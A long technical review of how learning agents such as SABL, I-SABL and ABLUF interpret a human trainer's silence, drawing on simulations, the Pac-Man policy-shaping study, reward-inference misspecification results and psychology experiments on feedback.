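Each simulated trainer chose a target policy at random and gave feedback according to the probability model that SABL and I-SABL use, with ε = 0.2. The tasks had 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 situations and 2, 3 or 4 actions, and the trainer's μ+ and μ− ranged from 0 to 0.8. The experiments compared I-SABL with balanced SABL, which had both μ values set to 0.1, and both learners had the correct ε. They acted at random throughout and only tracked the most likely policy, so neither could get more useful feedback by learning faster.

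I-SABL's lead grew as the trainer's μ+ and μ− moved apart, and it lost little or nothing when the two were equal. For example, after a wrong action, a trainer at (0.2, 0.8) punishes the agent 16% of the time and rewards it by mistake 16% of the time. These responses cancel out, so balanced SABL learns nothing from wrong actions on average. The trainer is silent the other 68% of the time, and for a learner that knows her strategy, each silence roughly halves the odds that the action was correct. Silence from a trainer at (0.5, 0.5) gives I-SABL no extra information.

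Loftin and colleagues published results for only one of the fifteen task sizes, which had 15 situations and four actions. They also left out trainers whose μ values add up to more than 1, which excludes every inactive trainer. The simulations therefore don't show how I-SABL would do with inactive trainers whose silence is still informative. Such trainers may have been common in the language-command study by Peng and colleagues.

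### Speed in the grid world

In the grid world, the agent had to work out which of 192 tasks the trainer had in mind, with ε = 0.05. This is how many steps each learner took, on average, before the right task became the most probable one, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44.4 ± 11.7 | 68.7 ± 20.5 | 76.2 ± 25.4 |
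| SABL, balanced | 46.7 ± 9.3 | 152.8 ± 27.9 | 190.9 ± 27.3 |
| SABL, reward-focused | 67.3 ± 21.1 | 65.0 ± 23.8 | failed in most runs |
| SABL, punishment-focused | 65.6 ± 20.6 | failed in most runs | 51.3 ± 17.9 |

Up to that point, the trainer gave this many rewards and punishments:

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 39.1 ± 10.4 | 54.1 ± 17.7 | 14.8 ± 3.9 |
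| SABL, balanced | 40.5 ± 8.1 | 71.4 ± 18.2 | 37.4 ± 4.5 |
| SABL, reward-focused | 60.0 ± 19.3 | 50.8 ± 20.4 | – |
| SABL, punishment-focused | 58.1 ± 18.5 | – | 11.1 ± 2.8 |

I-SABL learned 2.2 times as fast as balanced SABL with the reward-focused trainer and 2.5 times as fast with the punishment-focused one. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance. With the balanced trainer, the two learned at about the same speed.

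With the reward-focused trainer, I-SABL had to infer the strategy but needed only slightly more steps than SABL with the right setting (68.7 against 65). With the punishment-focused trainer, it needed about 50% more steps (76.2 against 51.3). The intervals overlap, so this gap may be due to chance, but it has a plausible explanation. At the start, the agent's three candidate strategies cancel out, so the first silence gives it no information about the task. Explicit signals would quickly reveal the strategy, but a punishment-focused trainer gives few of them to an agent that is doing well.

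These results also help answer a question the live study left open: whether a programmer could set SABL for a reward-focused trainer and skip the inference. That setting did well with the reward-focused trainer and tolerably with the balanced one. It would have suited the rat-task volunteers, who were rarely punishment-focused, but not the workers in the language-command study, who were punishment-focused more often than reward-focused. The main benefit of I-SABL is that the programmer doesn't have to know in advance which kind of trainer the agent will have.

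With the right setting, the trainer's strategy made little difference to SABL, which needed 47 to 65 steps. The wrong setting could triple the number of steps or prevent learning. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar pattern for agents that use people's actions to infer what they want. Assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more harm than any difference between the types.

### How the opposite setting fails

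Suppose a reward-focused trainer wants the agent to go to one square, but the agent heads for another. The programmer has set SABL for a punishment-focused trainer. The trainer stays silent after the agent's first wrong step, as she does after 86% of wrong steps. SABL treats the silence as approval and multiplies the odds that the step was correct by about six. The wrong goal becomes more probable, so the agent takes another step towards it, and the trainer stays silent again. She punishes about one wrong step in ten, but two more silences outweigh a punishment.

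The feedback gives the agent almost no sign that anything is wrong. This trainer is silent 86% of the time when the agent makes only mistakes, which is as often as a punishment-focused trainer would be silent with an agent that made none.

The table shows, for the reward-focused trainer, the average change that one step makes to the log odds that the step was correct. This measure makes the size of the problem easiest to see.

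| SABL's setting | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | +2.25 | −1.71 |
| Balanced | +2.50 | −0.15 |
| Punishment-focused | +2.76 | +1.41 |

Balanced SABL still learns from its mistakes, because the trainer's deserved punishments outnumber her mistaken rewards by about two to one, but it learns very slowly. This trainer responds to 86% of correct steps and 14% of wrong ones. She responded to 47% of balanced SABL's steps, which suggests that only about 45% of them were correct, compared with about 90% for I-SABL. Ignoring silence therefore left the agent walking the wrong way for much of the session, although it eventually succeeded.

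With the punishment-focused setting, taking a wrong action raises the agent's confidence in it, but taking a correct one raises confidence more. In a bandit task, an agent that tried all the actions equally often would therefore still find the right one. SABL gets stuck because it always takes the action that already has the highest probability, so it rarely discovers that another would have earned a reward. Some deliberate exploration would reduce the harm from the wrong setting but cause more mistakes during training.

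The reverse mismatch causes a different failure. When the trainer is punishment-focused but SABL's setting is reward-focused, SABL counts her silent approval as a sign of error. The log odds fall by 1.41 on average after a correct step and by 2.76 after a wrong one, so the agent keeps abandoning the correct action and returning to it. In a bandit task with four actions, it would end up taking the correct action only about 39% of the time, however long the training lasted.

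### Fewer signals from a punishment-focused trainer

The punishment-focused trainer gave I-SABL only 14.8 explicit signals on average, while the reward-focused trainer gave it 54.1. Loftin and colleagues explain that the agent makes fewer mistakes as it learns, so the punishment-focused trainer has less to punish. The agent interprets that trainer's silence as approval and keeps learning from it. A reward-focused trainer gives more signals as the agent improves, because it rewards most correct steps.

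The response rates suggest that the agent needed little correction. About 70 of its 76 steps must have been correct, and the trainer responded to about ten of those, with either a reward or a mistaken punishment. The other five or so signals followed actual errors. Balanced SABL needed 37.4 signals from the same trainer because it learned only from explicit signals. The trainer still had to watch every step, so the agent reduced the number of key presses more than the attention required.

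With the reward-focused trainer, I-SABL halved the number of steps but needed only about a quarter fewer signals than balanced SABL, a difference that could be due to chance. The claim that I-SABL learns from less feedback is therefore strongest for punishment-focused trainers, who were rare in the rat task.

### When the model of the trainer is wrong

All these trainers followed the learner's own model and made errors at the rate it assumed. In the grid world, the trainer's strategy was also one of the three that I-SABL considered, and the target task was always one of the 192 on its list. Loftin and colleagues chose extreme μ values partly to bring out the differences between the algorithms. The simulations therefore show that I-SABL can handle an unknown strategy when the rest of the model is right, but not how it performs with a trainer who responds late or loses interest. Later researchers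 have tested other learners with trainers who don't behave as the learner assumes.

Some more general results come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a person's reward function from her behavior. This requires a model of how people act on their goals, just as SABL requires a model of how trainers respond. Researchers have asked whether a small error in the model of behavior leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function.

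In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a mostly reassuring answer. They prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can ruin the inference, but their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the algorithm observes, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition called log-concavity, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to how they played.

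Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure can rate two reward functions as close even when the functions rank policies in opposite orders. Using a measure that avoids this, they prove that if an algorithm is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the reward it infers is no longer guaranteed to be close to the true one. However, the algorithm can be wrong by any amount about how noisy the person's choices are and still rank policies correctly.

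Small errors in SABL's settings look more like Hong and colleagues' case. If a trainer's true values are (0.1, 0.9) and the programmer enters (0.1, 0.8), the weight of a silence changes only from −1.82 to −1.73. Even an error that reverses the meaning of silence can do little harm if the two μ values are close together, because silence then has little weight, but swapping 0.1 and 0.9 is a large error. Hong and colleagues' bound also doesn't cover the loop that traps SABL, because their algorithm learns from actions the person chose, while SABL's own choices determine which actions get feedback.

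Assuming the wrong noise level is relatively harmless in SABL too, since the assumed ε doesn't affect which action balanced SABL ranks highest. But a noise setting can't represent a trainer's strategy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes a common way to model differences between people who compare an AI system's answers: give each person a single number for how rational their choices are. This number changes how much a person's feedback counts, but two trainers whose silences have opposite meanings differ in more than reliability. The guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also helps little here, since it covers people whose behaviour could be explained by a slightly different goal.

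I-SABL faces a further difficulty because it infers the goal and the trainer's habits together. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner can't reliably infer both from a single stream of behaviour just by preferring the simplest joint explanation. I-SABL avoids the most serious ambiguity because it takes the meaning of the two keys as given and assumes that the trainer is usually right.

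The closest parallel to the opposite setting is in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), which studies robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between. For example, if a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because it is the only one she noticed, a robot that thinks she also considered the cheap one concludes that she likes to pay more. Similarly, a strongly reward-focused trainer is in effect choosing between reward and silence, but an agent with the punishment-focused setting assumes she is choosing between punishment and silence. When she stays silent after a mistake, she is giving the more critical of her two responses, but the agent interprets it as the more favorable one.

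Freedman and colleagues found in simulations that errors with this structure could do the robot ten times as much harm as related errors, and in the extreme case led it to infer the opposite of the truth. Other errors did no harm on average. The researchers suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe policy when a person does something its model rules out. That wouldn't help SABL, because its model predicts silence. The simulations used demonstrations, so they support the comparison but don't measure how much harm such errors do when the feedback is silence.

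Evidence also suggests that tests with simulated people can favour the wrong learner. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compared two robots that learned which coloured tiles were safe from the path a person took. One assumed that the person was only trying to score points. The other assumed that she was also choosing her path to teach, so it read more into every step. The second robot did better with simulated teachers who behaved as it assumed. With real people who were asked to teach, it did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant.

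This was partly because people varied, and the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of those asked to teach. But when Milli and Dragan built this variation into the simulation, the second robot still did better, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. A model that allowed for a mixture of the two styles predicted people's paths far better but didn't make the robot's conclusions more accurate. I-SABL could likewise get better at predicting when a trainer will be silent without getting better at finding her target policy.

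Milli and Dragan also prove that wrongly assuming a person is teaching is at least as bad as wrongly assuming she isn't. The proof doesn't apply to silence, because it relies on the teacher adapting to the simpler robot, and a reward-focused trainer isn't adapting to a learner that ignores silence. But their experiment is a good reason to trust I-SABL's lead with real dog trainers more than its larger lead in the grid world, even though the study with trainers was small.

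## Experiments that change what silence means

I-SABL infers what a trainer's silence means from her other responses. A researcher can also tell trainers what their silence will mean and test whether this makes their feedback more useful. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues did this with 26 volunteers who judged moves in Pac-Man. Separately, they varied how the learner interpreted silence.

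### The Pac-Man study

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding a ghost. Each pellet earns 10 points, and clearing the board earns another 500. Each time step subtracts 1 point, and getting caught subtracts 500.

The volunteers played the game for five minutes and judged a practice video, pressing "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move to give them time. They then judged two more five-minute videos, on boards 2 and 3, still without any instructions about silence. Even with these pauses, they were silent 30% of the time on average.

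Next, the researchers revealed that the study was really about how Pac-Man should handle missing feedback, and gave new instructions:

- Thirteen trainers heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had not made a mistake. They should press "b" whenever it could have done better, stay silent when it acted reasonably well, and press "c" only when sure that it had taken the best action.
- The other thirteen heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it could have done better. They should press "c" when it acted reasonably well, stay silent when it was not doing very well, and press "b" only when sure of a serious mistake.

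Everyone then judged the same two videos again. The researchers had mirrored them left to right so that they would look new.

The videos showed games that the researchers had played, so all the trainers judged the same moves. This avoids a problem with the live rat-chasing trials, where a faster learner also changed the feedback it received. The drawback is that the trainers never saw how their silence affected a learner.

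The learner combined Q-learning, a standard method that learns from the game's score, with the policy shaping formula of Griffith and colleagues. The researchers set the trainer's consistency, C, to 0.7. For each action, the learner multiplied the probability from the score by the probability from the trainer's labels, then rescaled. It played 1,000 games with each set of feedback, and the researchers averaged the expected score of its current policy. Q-learning eventually masters these boards without the trainer's help, so the average mostly reflects how quickly the learner improved.

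| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle (a simulated trainer) | 444 | 372 |
| People with open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

### Why people beat the oracle

On board 2, people's feedback raised the score twice as much as the oracle's did, and on board 3 it raised the score more than three times as much. Cederborg and colleagues had expected people's feedback to be good but not as good as the oracle's.

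The oracle was a program that compared each move with a single policy that always won. It approved of moves that matched the policy and criticised those that didn't. When only one move would escape the ghost, its feedback was right. But many situations offer several good moves, and the oracle sometimes criticised a move that led to a win by another route, whereas people could approve of both routes.

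The oracle's mistake results from assuming that each situation has one correct action, as SABL does. The oracle applied its target policy without error, yet its labels were worse than those of people with no fixed policy in mind. It was silent only about moves it had not come across while learning its policy, so its silence meant "I don't know". The researchers gave people's silence two other meanings.

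### What the instructions changed

Telling trainers that silence meant "good" lowered the score by 15 points on board 2 and 42 on board 3. Telling them that silence meant "bad" lowered the score by only 3 points on each board, which could easily be chance.

The larger drops are probably real, though less certain than the published margins of error suggest. Those margins were calculated as if the 780 learning runs with open instructions were independent, but the feedback came from 26 people. Even if all the variation in scores came from differences between people, both drops would still be more than twice their standard error. Everyone judged the videos with open instructions first, so boredom might have worsened the second round, but it should have affected both groups.

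These scores may reflect how the learner treated silence rather than an inability of people to use silence to mean approval. The learner gave silence no meaning, and the instructions changed which judgements went unspoken. If most of the filmed moves were good, trainers who stayed silent after reasonably good moves withheld most of their feedback, much more than trainers who stayed silent after poor moves. A learner that ignores silence would then do worse with the first group even if both groups followed their instructions perfectly.

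The instructions also changed what the buttons meant. Trainers in the silence-is-good group were told to press "b" for any move that could have been better, while those in the other group were told to press it only for serious mistakes. The learner gave every "b" the same weight, so the silence-is-good group may have taught it to avoid moves that were merely second best. That group's instructions were also slightly inconsistent, since a move can be reasonably good and still leave room for improvement, which gave trainers grounds both to press "b" and to stay silent.

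### How the learner interpreted silence

Cederborg and colleagues also reused the feedback that trainers gave under the open instructions and changed only how the learner interpreted silence. Treating each silence as a "good" label improved learning on both boards. When they varied both the instructions and the learner's interpretation, treating silence as good still worked better than treating it as bad, even for trainers who had been told that silence meant bad.

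One explanation is that people naturally use silence as approval, a habit too strong for a few sentences of instruction to reverse. Another is that treating silence as good partly amounts to copying the player in the video. The researchers gave the learner one set of feedback that labelled every filmed move "good" and another that labelled every filmed move "bad". The "good" set worked significantly better, although neither contained any human judgement. A player that moves at random almost always dies, while the filmed Pac-Man won some of its games, so copying the filmed moves was a good start.

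The table uses Bayes' rule to show how strong this effect can be. For each of four hypothetical trainers, it gives the share of unanswered moves that are good. In one column, 80% of all the moves the trainers watch are good, as might happen with a competent player. In the other, 25% are good, as with an agent that guesses among four actions when only one is right.

| Silent after good moves | Silent after bad moves | Good share of silent moves, competent player | Good share of silent moves, guessing agent |
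|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% | 14% |
| 40% | 20% | 89% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 31% | 4% |

The first trainer's silence is not evidence either way, yet four out of five of the competent player's unanswered moves are good. The policy shaping formula starts every move at 50%, and counting silence as one "good" label raises this to 70%, which is closer to the true 80%. The second trainer is twice as likely to be silent after a bad move, so her silence is evidence of a mistake, but two thirds of the unanswered moves are still good. Most of this player's unanswered moves would be bad only if the trainer were more than four times as likely to be silent after a bad move as after a good one. A trainer in the silence-is-bad group could have followed her instructions fairly well without reaching that ratio.

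The success of the silence-is-good rule therefore doesn't show that people's silence meant approval. To find out whether it did, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with videos of a poor player. They say that answering the question would require tests in a variety of tasks, including ones where calling everything good doesn't help.

The last column of the table shows why the rule would be risky for an untrained agent. When the agent is guessing, most unanswered moves are wrong, even with the third trainer, who is twice as likely to be silent after a good move as after a bad one. The rule becomes safer as the agent improves, but it does the most harm at the start, when the agent most needs correction. It would also have failed with most volunteers in the rat task, because they were reward-focused.

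Cederborg and colleagues propose that a learner should work out on its own what silence means for each trainer, rather than apply a universal rule. I-SABL attempts this too, but they describe the possible meanings differently. Silence from some trainers might mark an action that is acceptable but not the best. From others, it might mark an action that is bad but not a critical mistake, or it might be useless. In the first two cases, silence is a middle grade between praise and criticism, which SABL doesn't have.

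### When people are the learners

Psychologists have studied the same question with human learners. Many of their experiments used concept tasks, in which people sort objects by a rule they have to discover, such as "large ones go on the left". One group hears "right" after correct answers and nothing after mistakes, as with a reward-focused trainer. Another hears "wrong" after mistakes and nothing after correct answers, as with a punishment-focused trainer.

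Siegel and Downey (1970) report in *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback* that earlier work, such as Buss and Buss (1956), suggested that "wrong" discourages an answer more strongly than "right" encourages one. Bourne (1966) objected that learners in those studies made more mistakes than correct responses, so the group that heard "wrong" got more feedback. For example, someone guessing among four possible answers would hear "wrong" three times out of four.

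When a trainer always responds to one kind of answer and never to the other, her silence is as informative as a word, so SABL with the matching setting would learn equally fast in both groups. The amount of spoken feedback can matter only if people don't make full use of the silences. Bourne's objection assumes that people learn nothing from silence.

Siegel and Downey tested the objection with 40 students, 20 in each group. They equalised how often students heard "right" or "wrong". The group that heard only "wrong" still did significantly better, although Siegel and Downey had expected the difference to disappear.

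This result fits the idea that people take silence to mean "carry on" unless they learn otherwise. That assumption is correct when a trainer speaks only after mistakes, but it misleads people when the trainer speaks only after successes. Alternatively, "Wrong" may have a stronger effect, as Buss and Buss thought, or people may find it easier to change an answer when they hear a word than when they have to notice that one is missing. The experiment shows that the two kinds of silence are not equally useful to people, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

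*Differential Effects of Nonreinforcement and Punishment in Humans* (Pineño, 2004) gives some support to the "carry on" explanation. Participants learned about two cues that sometimes led to a reward. On the other trials, one cue led to a neutral outcome and the other to an unpleasant one. People kept responding strongly to the first cue but much less to the second, so they didn't treat a missing reward as a punishment. However, both cues had sometimes led to a reward, which gave people a reason to persist. That reason is missing when a reward-focused trainer stays silent after an action she has never rewarded.

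### Complete silence

In *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning*, Lahey and Verplanck gave 48 students who didn't know German a list of German words, each with five English words to choose from. None of the English words was the real translation, and the researchers had picked the "correct" answers at random. Students went through the list five times. Half of them heard "right" or "wrong" after each choice, and the other half received no feedback.

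Students who heard "wrong" repeated their choice about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance with five options. Those who heard "right" repeated it more often, and those who heard nothing repeated it most often. This held in all four versions of the experiment, which used either 15 or 50 words and ran the five rounds either in one sitting or over five days.

The result matters for an old argument about punishment. In a similar experiment in 1934, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that people repeated answers called "wrong" at about the chance rate, and concluded that "wrong" had no effect. He assumed that people who heard nothing would also choose at random. Lahey and Verplanck found that their silent group repeated its choices 26 to 55 percentage points more often than students did after "wrong", so "wrong" had a large effect when compared with silence rather than chance. Thorndike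 made much the same mistake as a programmer who gives silence a value of zero and assumes that this is neutral.

Lahey and Verplanck conclude that making a choice is enough to make people more likely to repeat it. Stable preferences could produce the same pattern, because someone who thinks an English word sounds like the German one will probably think so again the next day. In either case, the students were not interpreting a trainer's silence, because they never heard "right" or "wrong" and so had no reason to treat silence as feedback on their answers.

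The psychologist Marvin Levine deliberately used this kind of silence. *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks* (Kenoyer, 1970) describes two of his procedures. In a 1963 experiment, every fourth problem was a test of four trials without feedback. Levine arranged the objects so that each of eight possible rules, such as "choose the large one", produced a different sequence of four choices. With two choices on each trial there are 16 possible sequences, so half of them matched no rule. Levine could therefore use a person's choices during the silence to infer which rule she was following. In a 1966 study, he gave feedback only on every fifth trial and used the four "blank" trials in between to identify the person's current rule.

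The method relies on people sticking to a rule when they get no feedback. If they took each silence as a sign of a mistake, they would keep switching rules, and their choices would often match no rule. But sticking to a rule doesn't show how they interpret silence, because a person who ignores it and a person who takes it as approval would both keep using the same rule. In the 1963 experiment, the instructions told people which problems were tests, which gave them good reason to ignore the missing feedback. Kenoyer warns that this may have changed how they behaved.

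Silence may also give people time to forget what they have learned, whereas SABL's table keeps its probabilities for as long as the trainer says nothing. Kenoyer fitted several models of memory to Levine's data and to data from his own experiment, which had no blank trials. In the model that best fitted Levine's data, people forgot at a steady rate, whatever feedback they received. In Kenoyer's experiment, forgetting depended on whether they had just heard "right" or "wrong". Kenoyer suggests that Levine's blank trials left a long gap in which people forgot which rules they had already ruled out.

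### Praise that fades

If a reward is a message, its absence can be one too. Ho and colleagues' garden-path experiments with a virtual dog support the view that rewards are messages, but they didn't vary the meaning of silence. "Doing nothing" was the midpoint of the response slider, and the instructions described the scale as balanced around it. In the first experiment, only about a tenth of responses fell at the midpoint, even though the slider started there.

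Two further experiments in the same paper measured how praise changes after a learner succeeds. The researchers programmed the dog to improve over several "days", whatever feedback it received. In the longer experiment, 41 people watched it become perfect by the fifth day and stay perfect for seven days. On a scale where 0.5 meant "Good dog!" and 1 meant a few treats, rewards for the intermediate steps fell by about 0.05 a day but were still about 0.43 on the twelfth day.

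Participants had to respond to every step, so the decline can't be due to missed key presses. It suggests that people want to give less praise for a skill the learner has mastered, even when praising takes no more effort than doing nothing. If trainers could choose not to respond, the same tendency might show up as silence after correct actions. But participants still gave substantial praise after a week of perfect performance, so designers shouldn't assume that a satisfied trainer will go silent at once.

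The decline also weakens one part of the case for feedback as communication. In the first experiment, a dog that walked a certain six-step loop would have gained 1.20 points on average. The gain fell to 0.67 after two perfect days and to 0.19, not significantly different from zero, after seven. A dog that only sought rewards could therefore exploit people's feedback less by then, at least on this loop. The interactive experiments, in which people kept rewarding a dog that exploited their rewards, are stronger evidence for feedback as communication.

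People also seem to expect a punishment to work through what it communicates. According to *Punishment*, they expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without imposing a loss to be as effective as one that imposes a loss. Silence also imposes no loss on the learner, but it can communicate disapproval only if the learner had reason to expect a response.

A learner's expectations depend partly on what she thinks the trainer believes about her. Ho and colleagues discuss research by Meyer and others on reactions to praise and criticism. When people thought a teacher didn't know their ability, they took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When they thought the teacher did know it, the pattern reversed, presumably because praise for an easy success suggests low expectations. Ho and colleagues propose a model in which feedback depends on the teacher's belief in the learner's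 competence as well as on whether the action was correct. Such a model could also account for fading praise. A trainer who believes the dog has mastered a step would be more likely to stay silent after a correct move than one who believes it is still guessing, whereas SABL uses the same μ+ for both trainers.

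## Models of unsure, inattentive and changing trainers

SABL and I-SABL assume a trainer who has one correct action in mind, watches every move and follows the same feedback strategy throughout. Real trainers may be unsure what they want, look away, or change how they respond as the agent improves. Each possibility affects what an agent can conclude from silence.

### Unsure trainers

Someone who wants a comfortable light for reading may like several brightness levels almost equally, so she may praise a level that is only close to her favourite, or not know what to say about it. SABL would count the praise as a mistake. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) presents a learner for such cases, ABLUF (Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback). It needs actions that lie on a scale, as light levels do, so that each has a distance d from the trainer's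 favourite. In its model, reward becomes less likely and punishment more likely as d grows.

He and colleagues also use the symbols μ+ and μ−, but with the reverse meaning. In SABL they are probabilities of staying silent, while in ABLUF they are the highest probabilities of responding. With r for the highest probability of a reward (ABLUF's μ+) and p for the highest probability of a punishment (ABLUF's μ−), the model is:

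k = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

P(reward) = r × k

P(punishment) = p × [1 − (1 − δ)k]

The closeness k is 1 for the best action and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A tolerant trainer has a large σ, so k falls slowly. The constant δ is 0.01 and leaves a slight chance of punishment even for the best action. (He and colleagues call it ε, but it isn't an error rate.)

Silence takes up the remaining probability:

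P(silence) = 1 − rk − p[1 − (1 − δ)k] = 1 − p − k[r − (1 − δ)p]

(The published inequality has a plus sign inside the last bracket, but the limit that follows it fits the correct formula.) If r is greater than (1 − δ)p, silence becomes more common as actions get worse, so it suggests a poor action. If r is smaller, silence suggests a good one. As in SABL, the meaning of silence depends on whether the trainer rewards or punishes more readily. The table gives the probability of silence for three hypothetical trainers with σ = 1.

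| Trainer (r, p) | Best action | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Mostly punishes (0.1, 0.9) | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Does both (0.9, 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A reward is weaker evidence here than in SABL. The trainer who mostly rewards is only about 1.6 times as likely to reward the best action as its neighbour, but she is four times as likely to be silent after the neighbour as after the best action. Her silence therefore distinguishes the two actions better than her rewards do, which can't happen in SABL.

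However, the formula can't describe a trainer who rewards the best action, punishes bad ones and says nothing about those in between. The probability of silence either rises or falls steadily with distance, so it never peaks in the middle. This is odd, because He and colleagues themselves suggest that no feedback might mean confusion, or "not bad" but not good.

### How ABLUF learns

ABLUF has to estimate the trainer's favourite actions, r, p and σ from the same feedback. I-SABL's method of averaging over all possible strategies would now need a third integral, over σ, which has no upper limit. He and colleagues avoid this by alternating between two steps after each response:

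1. Hold σ fixed. Average over the possible values of r and p, as I-SABL does for its two μ values, and choose the best action for each situation. Repeat until the choices stop changing.
2. Hold those choices fixed. Adjust σ slightly so that the model's feedback rates come closer to the observed ones.

The second step doesn't need r or p, because each cancels in a ratio. Suppose the trainer has rewarded the best action on 90% of tries and its neighbour on 50%. The model predicts that the neighbour's rate divided by the best action's rate is rk/r = k, so k should be about 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. For actions one step apart, this gives a σ of about 0.92. For punishments, ABLUF makes the same comparison with the action the trainer dislikes most.

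He and colleagues give the upper limit of r as 1 − δ in their integral but as 1 − p in their text. Their prior density fits the lower of the two. That limit would exclude the trainer in the last row of the table, who responds to almost everything.

### Dogs and lights

Forty people trained a virtual dog in a harder version of the rat task. A rat appeared on one of four sides and ran to one of six points there, and the dog chose a point to run to. The rat usually went near a certain point but not always, so a good choice could fail and a poor one succeed. Each person trained the dog with ABLUF, with I-SABL and with UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that favours actions with high average feedback but adds a bonus for those it has tried less. UCB counted silence as zero.

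With ABLUF, people finished training sooner, the dog caught more rats per round, and its final policy was closer to the best one (p < 0.01 for all three). However, the task suited ABLUF because the rat's position and the dog's chance of catching it both followed the same bell-shaped curve that ABLUF assumes for feedback.

In the other trial, forty students in a real room taught a system their preferred brightness for reading, watching videos and talking, with ten levels to choose from. In a fourth condition, they set the light themselves, to show how quickly people find a level they like without an algorithm.

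| Method | Steps per situation | Total squared distance from the preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 | 13.33 |
| Students set the light directly | 7.85 | 17.75 |
| I-SABL | 8.21 | 23.22 |
| UCB | 14.72 | 40.48 |

ABLUF did better than the students on their own, partly because the students tended to overshoot. If the light was too bright, they often went straight to a very dark setting and needed more steps to correct it.

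ABLUF's lead over I-SABL may have little to do with silence. ABLUF models neighbouring light levels as similar, so it learns about several from one response, whereas I-SABL treats the ten levels as unrelated. Comparing ABLUF with a version that ignored silence would have shown how much silence contributed, but He and colleagues didn't test one.

The students in this trial also had three feedback buttons, one of them labelled "No Feedback", and the system waited for them to press one. Pressing "No Feedback" was a deliberate choice, closer to giving a middle grade than to saying nothing. A student who was distracted or had lost interest couldn't give that response simply by doing nothing, so the result doesn't show that ABLUF can interpret ordinary silence.

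He and colleagues also tested simulated trainers whose feedback didn't follow the bell-shaped curve. The program chose their response rates at random, except that the best action always had the highest chance of reward and the lowest chance of punishment. ABLUF still beat I-SABL and UCB. The researchers call this the worst case, but these trainers still watched every action and never changed their habits.

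In simulations with a true σ of 1, ABLUF, which estimates σ, generally did better than versions that fixed σ at 0.1 or 3, but a version that fixed it at 1 did better than ABLUF. ABLUF's estimate was poor with nine actions and four situations because 15 steps per situation provided too little feedback.

### Trainers who choose their examples differently

Trainers can also differ in which examples they give. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) describes a robot that has to sort screws into "short" and "long" without knowing where the person draws the line. Each round, the person points to one short screw. If she always picks the longest short screw, the line must be just above that screw's length, but if she picks at random, the line could be much higher.

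Like the grid-world version of I-SABL, the robot keeps a probability for every combination of goal (here, where the line is) and teaching strategy, and updates them all after each thing the person does. Losey and O'Malley's version is more general because a teaching strategy can be any habit that affects what a person does, including when she stays silent.

They compared this robot with others that assumed everyone used the same strategy, and with one that allowed for both strategies but never updated their probabilities. Across 100,000 simulated people, the robot that kept learning about the strategy made the fewest sorting errors. In one test, 90% of people pointed to screws near the line, but the robots started with equal probabilities for the two strategies. The robot that never updated these probabilities did worse than one that assumed everyone used the more common strategy. The robot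 that did update them came to perform as well as one that was given each person's strategy from the start.

Losey and O'Malley also simulated people who demonstrated routes through a grid, with a bias towards either high-reward or low-reward squares. The robot that inferred the bias lost less reward than robots that assumed either extreme. The result is weaker than it sounds because the simulated people were spread evenly between the extremes, so assuming no bias, as earlier methods did, would have been a better guess than either extreme. Losey and O'Malley didn't include a robot that assumed no bias in the comparison.

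When some demonstrated moves were random, which the model didn't allow for, the robot estimated the bias less accurately but chose routes almost as well. An agent may therefore be able to learn what a trainer wants without estimating her habits precisely. All this evidence comes from simulations, and none of it concerns silence.

Losey and O'Malley consider the reverse problem, in which a robot teaches a person, and suggest that the robot choose its actions partly to find out how the person learns. An agent could similarly test what a trainer's silence means by repeating one action already known to be right and one known to be wrong, and seeing which gets a response. This would require the agent to make a mistake on purpose.

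### Nobody watching

A trainer who has stepped away is silent whatever the agent does. Adding an "absent" state to SABL's model is a simple way to allow for this. If the trainer is away with probability q in any given round, the probability of silence becomes q plus (1 − q) times its old value. The table shows the results for a reward-focused trainer with μ values of (0.1, 0.9) and ε = 0.05.

| Chance that she is away (q) | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Change in the log odds of "correct" |
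|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 | −1.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.89 | −1.05 |
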